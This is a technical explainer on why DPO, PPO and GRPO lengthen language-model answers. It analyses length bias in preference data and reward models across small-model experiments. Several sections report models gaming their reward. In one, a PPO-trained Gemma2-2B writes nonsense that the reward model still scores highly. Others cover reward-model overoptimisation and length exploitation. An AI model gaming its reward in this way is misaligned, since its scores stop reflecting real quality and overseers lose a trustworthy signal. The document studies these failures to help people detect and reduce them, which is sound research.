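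The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. A run with a low learning rate or few steps will stop short of it and lengthen responses less. With limited data, DPO's loss also has no unique minimum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, where one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. A model that splits its responses evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does a model that almost always writes C, which no rater has seen. DPO could therefore reach the same training loss while lengthening responses by more or less than the formula predicts.

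Finally, the SFT model's answers may differ from those in the dataset. If they are shorter and more uniform, there is less to amplify. If the model sometimes fails to stop, preference training can make that rare failure common, even when the preference for length is very weak. With the HH slope and β = 0.1, training to the optimum makes a 1,000-token answer about 750 times as likely relative to a 78-token one as it was before. Suppose one SFT response in a thousand has 1,000 tokens because the model failed to stop, and all the others have 78. At the optimum, 43 percent of the trained model's responses would have 1,000 tokens.

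### The same gap from raters who ignore length

The calculation shows that a small preference for length is enough to double the output. That preference isn't necessarily spurious, because raters who don't care about length could produce the same gap.

Suppose half of all responses include a 40-token worked example and are otherwise like the rest. When only one response in a pair has an example, raters choose it 60 percent of the time because the example helps them. Chosen responses are then 4 tokens longer on average, almost the same gap as in HH. At β = 0.1, training turns those 1.5 to 1 odds into about 58 to 1, so 98 percent of the trained model's responses include an example and the average length rises by 19 tokens. All of the added text is useful, and length stops growing there because a response that already has an example gains nothing from more words.

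In this case the 4-token gap reflects a good preference, and a reward model that learned only length from it would have learned the wrong thing. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that preference data alone is not always enough to distinguish a spurious feature from one that matters, however many pairs it contains.

### Does DPO favour length because it sums over tokens?

Long answers are often attributed to the DPO loss as well as to the data. DPO's implicit reward sums one log-ratio per token, so a longer response contributes more terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model,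 also states that the margin grows with the number of tokens, and gives this as a reason to average over tokens rather than sum.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims nearly the opposite, that the loss can favour shorter responses because longer ones have lower log-probabilities. This overlooks that DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which are also lower for longer responses. At the start of training, the policy and reference models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero regardless of response length.

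The argument is stronger for losses without a reference model, but the opposite can still happen. *SimPO* (2024) describes such a loss, which normally averages over tokens. When the averaging was removed, the trained model's scores rose strongly with length. A likely reason is that long chosen responses start with much lower scores than short rejected ones, so those pairs change the model most during training. A short chosen response often starts with the higher score, so the model learns little from the pair.

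To see what happens in DPO after the first step, suppose that training changes the log-probability of every token by the same amount c. The gap between the two implicit rewards is then

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta c\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) = \beta c\,d$$

The longer response gets the higher reward if c is positive, and the shorter one does if c is negative. This is the length-only reward from before, with s = βc, so training pushes c upwards only if chosen responses are longer on average. When the average lengths are equal, the first step doesn't change c.

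The sum makes it easy for the model to express a length preference, but the data determine whether it favors longer or shorter answers. The change at each token can be small. On HH with β = 0.1, c would need to be only about 0.007, which makes each token 0.7 percent more probable.

Lu and colleagues add that overestimated rewards contribute more to the updates. A long chosen response puts more tokens into an update, but the DPO gradient also multiplies each pair by βσ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. A pair with a gap of 1 gets a weight of 0.27β, while a pair with a gap of −1 gets 0.73β. If the model starts to favour length more than the data warrant, the pairs with short chosen responses get more weight and counteract the shift.

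To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on long chosen responses averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks, close to the 52.0 from the full dataset. The model trained on short ones averaged 40.6 and scored 6 for following instructions, compared with 38 for the other model. When they counted an equal number of tokens from both responses, the average for the model trained on the short set recovered to 49.7.

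The experiment is good evidence that the sum matters, but weaker evidence that it favours long answers, because length predicts the choice perfectly in both sets. When the chosen responses are short, DPO can widen the gap on every pair by making all the text less probable, which would plausibly damage a model. When they are long, the equivalent is making all the text more probable, which is harder because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to one.

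Results from reinforcement learning are another reason to doubt that summing log-ratios is the main cause. A reward model gives each response a single score without such a sum, yet PPO still lengthened answers on all three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied.

### When chosen responses become less probable

The idea of a uniform increase runs into a further problem: chosen responses often become less probable during DPO. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain why this should happen. Averaged over text that the reference model writes, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence:

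$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

The average log-ratio on the reference model's own responses starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference model. If SFT used the chosen responses, the reference model's outputs resemble them, so the chosen responses' log-ratios should fall too. In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell after such SFT, although the gap between them widened. Without SFT, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

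The drop in probability can be large. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on HH and found that the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and of rejected responses by 26.4. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after one epoch of DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a substantial share of the 92,900 chosen TL;DR summaries had become much less probable.

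A model can learn to write more while typical chosen responses become less probable, because the drop need not be spread evenly over tokens. If it were, the summed log-ratio would favour short responses. For example, in the HH prediction for β = 0.1, suppose the reference model ends its response with the same probability at every position, about 1.3 percent, which gives roughly exponential lengths. The optimum lowers this probability to about 0.6 percent and makes all other tokens 0.7 percent more probable. An 80-token response loses more on the end-of-sequence token than it gains on the other 79, for a total log-ratio of −0.24. A 300-token response has a total of +1.34. The break-even length is about 113 tokens, well above the average for chosen responses.

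A fall in the log-probabilities of chosen responses doesn't necessarily mean that the model is learning to be brief. Plotting the log-ratio against response length on held-out pairs would be more informative than the average log-ratio.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) notes that when a preferred response becomes less probable, other responses must become more probable, and these may be undesirable. The DPO loss doesn't determine which ones, so they could be longer or shorter than anything in the dataset. Adding an SFT term limits how much probability the preferred responses lose. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a run with such a term, and with log-ratios averaged over tokens, in which the preferred responses' rewards stayed within about 0.07 of zero while the rejected ones' fell to −14.2.

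On text that the trained model writes itself, by contrast, the summed log-ratio tends to rise as the response goes on. The model more often picks the tokens that training has made more probable, so the average log-ratio at each step can't be negative. In *LaSeR* (2025), the sum rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions that a reasoning model with seven billion parameters wrote for one competition problem. This rise can occur even if training never favoured length, so a correlation between implicit reward and length in a model's own samples is weak evidence that its preference data made it write more.

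## Does DPO lengthen the responses of models with one to three billion parameters?

At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO can double the length of a model's responses. Park and colleagues showed this with Pythia 2.8B on the HH and TL;DR datasets. They ran SFT and then DPO, updating all of the model's weights and using the original DPO code with its default settings.

For each dataset, they trained models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled answers from each model to 256 held-out prompts. The answers averaged about twice the length of the responses in the data, and they got longer as β fell. For β = 0.1, the length-slope calculation predicts answers 2.2 times the starting length on HH and 1.7 times on TL;DR, so the measured doubling is roughly what a slight preference for length should produce.

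Sampling error is too small to explain the increase. Even if answer lengths had a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the average of 256 answers would have a standard error of about 9 tokens, and the increase on HH is close to 80. Park and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, as the calculation assumes. Always choosing the most probable token may produce different lengths from the same model.

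The responses may be longer because the models sometimes failed to stop before the generation cap of 512 tokens, which is more than six times the length of the average HH response. For such failures alone to double the HH average, about 18 percent of all answers would have to reach the cap. The four DPO answers that Park and colleagues print as examples all end properly, which is mild evidence against this explanation.

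Those examples also show what the extra words can look like, though Park and colleagues chose them to illustrate failures of ordinary DPO. In one, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model writes a long paragraph that suggests buying the driver's manual for about $60 and says twice that renting is good for the environment. In another, a woman complains that her husband of 17 years refuses to go on dates. The DPO model's summary describes him as a boyfriend of two years and repeats the complaint in a second paragraph.

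### How quickly does the length grow?

On HH with β = 0.1, Park and colleagues followed a model through two epochs, or passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first epoch, its answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. HH contains about 161,000 pairs, according to Lu and colleagues, so a tenth of an epoch is about 126 updates of 128 pairs each. The default settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first 150 updates, which means the length had nearly doubled before the learning rate reached its full value.

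The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked at this point, although the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from the reference model afterwards. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for long answers and fails to learn subtler features of the data.

The later part of the run is stronger evidence of length exploitation than the early part. At first, length and win rate rose together, and some of the added text may have been useful. After the win rate peaked, the answers kept getting longer but did not win more often. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which alone would have raised the win rate further, so either that preference levels off or the answers were getting worse in other ways.

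Because of this timing, a student who stops training early to save money may avoid some of the growth in response length, but probably not most of it. Saving a few checkpoints from the first hundred or so updates would show how much of the growth happens that early.

### Does the model extrapolate beyond its data?

Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the longer responses by comparing the implicit reward with response length. They found little or no correlation on responses from the dataset, but on answers the trained model had written itself, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in the reward. They conclude that the added length comes from out-of-distribution exploitation, meaning that the implicit reward tends to be higher for longer responses on text unlike the training data.

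Rafailov and colleagues describe how this could happen in their study of over-optimisation. They treat each token as a decision. The value of reaching a given point in a response depends on the values of all the tokens that could come next:

$$V(x,y_{<t}) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(x,y_{<t},a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of writing token $a$ next, including whatever may follow it. When β is small, $V$ is close to the highest $Q$ among the possible tokens. Most of those tokens never appeared at this point in the training data, so their values are guesses, and a single large overestimate can raise $V$. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so overestimating the value of later text cannot raise its $Q$. These errors should therefore favour continuing over stopping, and more so when β is low.

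Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem in which it chose one of three actions at each step. They gave it three example sequences and one preference pair. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. This supports the general idea of extrapolation, but every sequence in the toy problem has the same number of steps, so the experiment can't show that extrapolation favours length.

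The out-of-distribution explanation is compatible with the calculation, which requires only a small length slope learned from the data. The estimated slope for HH is 0.00072 per token, and response lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so a one-standard-deviation difference in length changes the reward by only about 0.05. If everything else makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1, length explains about 0.3 percent of the variance for HH and about 4 percent for TL;DR. Plotting reward against length for the responses in either dataset would show almost no correlation, but after division by β these slopes are large enough to lengthen the output substantially.

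The high correlation on the model's own answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since log-ratios tend to rise with length on such text anyway. Suppose that each token's contribution is small and independent, that the contributions have nothing to do with length, and that lengths are roughly exponential. The share of variance that length explains is then

$$R^2 \approx \frac{K}{K+2}$$

where $K$ is the average log-ratio for a whole response, which is also its KL divergence from the reference model. A divergence of 0.86 gives 30 percent and a divergence of 1.7 gives 46 percent. A model could therefore produce the numbers that Park and colleagues observed without having learned any preference for length. Their range also includes models trained with a length penalty, whose answers were only a little longer than the SFT model's.

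Extrapolation is more plausible as a major cause on TL;DR than on HH. If HH lengths are roughly exponential, about 14 percent of the training responses are at least twice the average length, so the data include many answers as long as the ones the model learns to write. TL;DR summaries vary much less in length. If their lengths are normally distributed, only about one in 300 would be at least twice the average, so a model that doubles its output has almost no training examples of that length.

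A fairer test would use the trained model to score answers sampled from the SFT model. DPO hasn't altered those answers, so their rewards don't rise automatically with length. If the slope of reward against length is too small to account for the measured growth in response length, extrapolation is the better explanation.

### Do smaller models rely more on length?

Park and colleagues used one model size in their main experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β and three loss functions. The 1-billion-parameter model needed only two A40 GPUs, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model needed four.

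The losses differ in how they treat the gap Δ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | The loss always falls, but ever more slowly |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (Δ − 1)² | The loss rises again once the gap exceeds 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − Δ) | The loss stays at zero once the gap reaches 1 |

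IPO should lengthen responses less than DPO at the same β. For a reward that depends only on length, the IPO loss is lowest when the slope is E[d]/E[d²], where d is again the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. This is half DPO's approximate slope. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO models generally stayed closer to the reference model, but their plots don't show whether the responses were also shorter.

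To measure reliance on length, they sampled answers from each model and fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})} = \hat\gamma\,|y^{(i)}| + \epsilon^{(i)}$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the increase in the log-ratio per token and $\epsilon^{(i)}$ is whatever length doesn't explain for answer $i$. They fitted this separately for each model size and checkpoint, and plotted R², the share of the variation that length explains.

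Length explained much more of the variation (a higher R²) for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more at every size when the model had a smaller divergence budget, meaning it stayed closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features such as length.

The two findings can't both be side effects of divergence. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did. If only divergence mattered, its R² should have been lower than theirs, but it was higher. The budget finding also conflicts with the formula K/(K + 2), in which R² rises with divergence. The automatic accumulation of log-ratios therefore doesn't fully explain these results.

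However, a high R² does not mean that responses became much longer. R² measures how closely the log-ratio follows length, whereas growth depends on how steeply it rises. For a small change, the average length grows by about the slope times the variance of the reference model's lengths, which is about 186 for TL;DR. Consider two imaginary models, with both quantities measured on the reference model's answers:

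| | Slope per token | Standard deviation from other features | R² | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 2 tokens |
| Model B | 0.14 | 5 | 13% | 26 tokens |

Model A has learned only a very weak preference for length. Model B has learned a much stronger one, but it has also learned a lot about other features, which lowers its R².

In the real results, too, the length increase and R² moved in opposite directions as β changed. On TL;DR, Park and colleagues' models wrote longer answers at a lower β, which permits more divergence, while Rafailov and colleagues found a higher R² when there was less divergence.

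The 1B result could have a similar explanation. A weak model may have the same length slope as a stronger one but learn less about what makes a good summary, so that length accounts for a larger share of what it learns. The win rates are consistent with this, since both larger models clearly beat the 1B model. None of Rafailov and colleagues' plots shows average response length by model size, so their results don't establish that smaller models become more long-winded.

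The equation also has no intercept, which can inflate R² if the software measures variation from zero rather than from the average. In that case, even answers of identical length could give a high R² if most of their log-ratios were positive. The values are therefore not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' 30 to 46 percent.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the study on HH with Gemma2-2B, a newer model from Google. The win rate again depended on how far the model moved from its reference, but they did not plot response length.

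### Newer models and smaller changes

Other experiments with models of about three billion parameters found much smaller changes in length. In one, Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-2 on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the others, which used ordinary DPO as a baseline for the paper's method and tested the models on AlpacaEval.

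| Model | Source of prompts | Approximate updates | Average length | Change | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | UltraFeedback | 480 | 252 → 276 | +9% | 5.9 → 6.5 out of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 470 | 2,041 → 2,094 | +3% | 19.3% → 28.0% wins |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 70 | 2,041 → 1,970 | −3% | 19.3% → 20.5% wins |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 70 | 2,145 → 2,100 | −2% | 20.1% → 19.6% wins |

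The AlpacaEval lengths are probably in characters, the unit that benchmark uses, although Li and colleagues call them tokens. The percentages are the same either way. Changes of 45 to 71 characters amount to about one short sentence and could easily be noise.

The Phi-2 result shows how much the dataset matters. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2 on UltraFeedback using the same set-up as for Pythia, with β = 0.1 and a model of almost the same size, yet the average length rose by only 9 percent, with increases of 13 percent in the first turn of the conversation and 5 percent in the second. UltraFeedback has little overall tilt towards longer responses, so the calculation would suggest a small increase. The dataset's tilt may not be the only reason, because the Phi-2 model also started with much longer answers than those in HH, and the benchmark's questions differ from HH's dialogues.

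Li and colleagues built the preference pairs for the Llama and Qwen models in the table from each model's own responses instead of using ready-made pairs. Each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, or ten to every HelpSteer2 prompt. A separate reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. The responses therefore resembled what the model would write anyway, which leaves less room for extrapolation at the start of training.

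The two null results on HelpSteer2 are weak evidence that DPO doesn't lengthen responses, because training barely changed the models. Qwen's win rate didn't improve, and Llama's rose by about one percentage point. HelpSteer2 has only about 9,000 prompts, so one epoch took about 70 updates. After training, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards averaged less than 0.12 for Llama, which corresponds to a predicted probability of at most 53 percent that the chosen response is preferred.

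After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama's win rate rose by almost nine percentage points and its length-controlled win rate by eight, while its answers grew by only 3 percent. DPO can thus improve a three-billion-parameter model by a judge's standards without making it noticeably more verbose.

The lengths of the training pairs partly explain this. Llama's chosen responses to UltraFeedback prompts were on average 91 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, so the pairs had no overall bias towards length for training to amplify. But the simple rule for growth, which divides the average gap by β, would predict that responses shrink by 910 tokens at β = 0.1, which is about twice their original length.

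A few extreme pairs probably caused the bad prediction. The length differences reach more than 4,000 tokens in both directions, which suggests that some responses never stopped, but the median difference was only 16 tokens. Rejecting a few endless responses makes the mean difference strongly negative, even if length has little effect on how the reward model ranks answers of normal length. Anyone predicting growth from a dataset should therefore remove unfinished responses first, or at least check the median difference as well as the mean.

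Li and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B are another reason not to rely on the average gap. Its chosen responses to UltraFeedback prompts were also shorter than the rejected ones, by 29 tokens on average, but DPO lengthened its answers by 14 percent. This doesn't show that larger models are more susceptible, because the 8B run used a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the 3B Llama. In the earlier DPO experiment by Tsymboi and colleagues, another 8B model's benchmark answers grew 49 percent longer, so results vary widely at that size too.

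The instruction-tuned models also started from a different point than Pythia, because Meta and Alibaba had already trained them to write full answers of roughly 450 tokens on AlpacaEval. Any lengthening from that training is therefore part of the baseline. A student who starts from a base model and runs a short SFT stage is closer to Park and colleagues' set-up and has more reason to expect a large change in length.

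Evidence on newer models with one or two billion parameters is harder to use. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) included OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B in a comparison of preference datasets. But they trained with a length-normalised version of DPO and compared the results on 14 benchmarks, most of which require a multiple-choice answer, a number or code. The benchmark scores can't show whether ordinary DPO would have made these models more verbose in conversation.

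The closest repeat of Park and colleagues' TL;DR experiment on a newer model is also by Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-3B base model on the chosen summaries and then applied DPO to the existing pairs. They report win rates and count any summary above a certain length as a loss, so a model can't win with very long summaries, but the results don't show how much its typical summary grew. Their β was 0.01, a fifth of the lowest value that Park and colleagues tried, so counting the tokens in those summaries would be a demanding test of whether the doubling also occurs in a newer model.

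## Do small reward models and reinforcement learning produce the same effect?

PPO also lengthens the responses of small models, but the most careful experiment left little room for the responses to grow. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size with four random seeds. The PPO models generally wrote longer summaries than the SFT models. Two of the three model sizes are practical for a small pipeline, but the amount of computing isn't, since each PPO run covered a million summaries on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

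Under the 53-token cap, the model always wrote 53 tokens, and the code discarded everything after the first end-of-sequence token. If the SFT summaries averaged 37 tokens, like those in the preference data, PPO could have lengthened them by at most 43 percent. Park and colleagues allowed their DPO models up to 512 tokens on the same dataset, and lengths doubled, so comparing the two results can't show which method has the larger effect.

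The fixed score of −1 for a summary without an end token does not always deter a model from leaving summaries unfinished. Huang and colleagues shift the reward so that human-written reference summaries average zero. Two finished summaries they print from the 1B SFT model score −3.4 and −4.0, so a model that writes such summaries would gain by not finishing them. The −1 is a penalty only when finished summaries score above it, as the PPO model's summaries of the same two posts do. The trained models did learn to stop, but a student with a different reward model should check its typical scores before copying the −1.

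### Are the longer summaries better?

In one printed example, a man who lives with his girlfriend has feelings for a friend. The 1B SFT model summarises his post in 18 words: he has feelings for a friend and can't get them out of his head. The PPO model uses 31 words and adds that he has been with his girlfriend for five years and still loves her. It also drops pronouns and articles, which makes sense under a tight length limit.

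To check whether length explained the PPO models' higher win rates, Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by the ratio of their length to the reference summary's. GPT-3.5 judged each summary against the reference. PPO models won more often than SFT models at every ratio, so length alone didn't explain the improvement. This comparison is imperfect because a model's short summaries may describe different posts from its long ones, and PPO can change which posts get short or long summaries. The PPO models' win rate also rose with length, which Huang and colleagues note could reflect either GPT-3.5's preference for longer summaries or a real advantage of longer summaries.

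An optional step called reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. At equal lengths, models trained with and without it did about equally well. The formula suggests why the summaries got shorter. If $r_t$ is the reward at one token, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens in the batch, whitening gives

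$$r'_t = \frac{r_t-\mu}{\tau} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\tau} + \mu\Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it acts as a reward or penalty for length. Suppose every summary has 40 tokens and gets a reward of 3 points at its last token and nothing before. Then $\mu$ is 0.075, $\tau$ is about 0.47, and each extra token subtracts about 0.04 points on the reward model's original scale. That is almost three times the estimated length slope for TL;DR, 0.0142. This example ignores the KL penalty and assumes that the code leaves out padding.

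Two of the four 1B runs moved very far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. These summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, yet received higher rewards than those from the other runs. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for the 2.8B one. A student who trains a reward model this small may therefore see the reward rise and the length stay the same while the text deteriorates.

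### Reward models can prefer longer or shorter answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Maths is useful for testing length bias because a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words.

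The first two columns of numbers below give the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The other two give the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, for general requests from AlpacaEval and for GSM8K. They come from a separate test in which the reward models scored 64 responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Correct preferred, concise | Correct preferred, verbose | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K |
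|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | 0.030 |

OpenAssistant's 2023 DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths. Its 83.7 percent on verbose solutions therefore comes almost entirely from a preference for the longer text. The model would look quite accurate on a benchmark where correct answers happened to be longer.

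The newer models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's accuracy drops 12 percentage points when the correct solution is verbose, so wordiness makes it prefer a wrong solution to a right one on about one problem in eight. The developers curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* also interprets the result as overcorrection, but allows that the curation may have made the reward models rely on some other feature that nobody measured.

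The test has no verbose incorrect solutions, which makes the reversal harder to interpret. A model told to pad a solution may add mistakes or confusing steps, and a reward model that gives a lower score for these isn't biased against length. Scoring padded versions of the wrong solutions as well would help to show whether the reward model is penalizing length or these flaws.

Skywork-Qwen-0.6B doesn't penalise length everywhere, either. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, its scores correlate with length at 0.465, not far below DeBERTa's 0.611. But those figures pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers.

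### How much does a small correlation matter?

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for it. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, analyses the case where rewards only mark answers right or wrong. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, the number that sets how strongly the token is reinforced, and the advantages of the responses in a group sum to zero. GRPO therefore pushes towards longer responses only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones.

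A similar calculation works for a learned reward. Let $A_i$ be the advantage of response $i$ and $\ell_i$ its length, in a group of $G$ responses. If the loss weights all tokens equally, the net push towards length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\ell_i = G\,\rho\,\sigma_\ell$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length within the group and $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. *Cliff* concludes that a model can't exploit length under GRPO, because longer responses gain nothing unless they are more often correct. A learned reward offers no such protection, since $\rho$ can be positive when the longer responses are no better.

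The correlations in the table are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured for their 7B reward models, but they can still make responses noticeably longer. If the correlation is 0.088, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and β = 0.1, the earlier rule (covariance divided by β) predicts about 88 extra tokens.

Of the two smallest models in the table, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is still the better choice for a student. When each model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, Skywork's choice was correct 65.8 percent of the time and DeBERTa's 32.8 percent. But a model trained to avoid length bias may still show it on a particular set of prompts. A student can check for this before any reinforcement learning by sampling several responses per prompt from the SFT model, scoring them with the reward model and computing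 the correlation between length and score within each prompt. The same check works for a reward model trained from scratch.

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that takes fairly little compute. They average the reward model's internal activations over verbose solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction before the model computes its score. This reduced DeBERTa's preference for verbose correct solutions from 83.7 to 46.6 percent but raised Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's from 67.5 to 75.9 percent. The repair didn't fully generalize to RewardBench 2, where the Skywork model's scores remained about as correlated with length as before.

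### PPO on a two-billion-parameter model

Gemma2-2B gives a clearer view of what happens to length after PPO. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained it on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples, with a reward model built from the same base model. They compared ordinary PPO with several ways of changing the reward, including their own, Preference As Reward (PAR):

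$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the new response, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ is its score for one of $M$ responses that the SFT model generated for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, PAR is the average probability that a rater would prefer the new response to one of these. PAR can't exceed 1, so once the new response scores well above the others, raising its score further barely increases PAR.

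The table shows AlpacaEval results after one epoch, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

| Model | Average length | Win rate against SFT | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 899 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 2,008 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| PPO, reward model with a separate length output | 3,672 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
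| PPO, log-sigmoid reward | 1,556 | 53.8% | 47.6% |
| PPO, reward rescaled by its running range | 1,159 | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| PPO, PAR | 1,207 | 75.4% | 70.8% |

Length more than doubled under ordinary PPO, but the model was writing nonsense. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced phrases such as "fuse captivating cosmic threads". The reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed, so the model was certainly exploiting the reward model. But the average length doesn't show how much of the reward came from writing more.

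The log-sigmoid run looks more like length exploitation than the PAR run does. Its answers were 73 percent longer than the SFT model's and won slightly more than half of the comparisons, but its adjusted win rate was below half. PAR's answers were 34 percent longer, and most of its gain remained after the adjustment.

Surprisingly, the longest outputs came from the reward model with a separate length output, a design by Chen and colleagues meant to remove length from the quality score. Low correlation with length on existing responses evidently didn't protect the reward model from the strange text that PPO produced. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show what a model will do once training has changed the responses.

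Stopping earlier would have avoided the collapse. At its best checkpoint within the epoch, ordinary PPO had a length-controlled win rate of 70.5 percent, about the same as PAR's 69.4. The KL coefficient was only 0.005. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved.

Also, an unmodified reward might lengthen answers more than these runs show. The published algorithm subtracts 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, whichever reward the run uses. If the lengths in the table are in characters, as is usual for AlpacaEval, PAR's answers average roughly 300 tokens, which is where the penalty begins.

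For HH, Fu and colleagues plot reward and win rate but don't report lengths. Their example of a failure from ordinary PPO on that dataset is still fluent. When a user asks the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it describes beaches, snorkelling and spas without mentioning a price.

### Does GRPO avoid the problem?

When Fu and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, they saw no reward hacking. The win rate declined slightly late in training, but so did the reward. They attribute this to GRPO having no critic, whose estimates become unstable when rewards are large. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect.

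This doesn't stop a model from learning to write more. In Li and colleagues' GRPO experiments on Qwen3 models, length grew steadily during training and roughly doubled. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found much less growth with Qwen3-4B. They trained it with a close relative of GRPO, using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B and the PAR formula. The average response, including the model's reasoning, grew 11 percent, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. The model's creative-writing score almost tripled, while its score for following precise instructions fell slightly. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller growth to the reward model alone.

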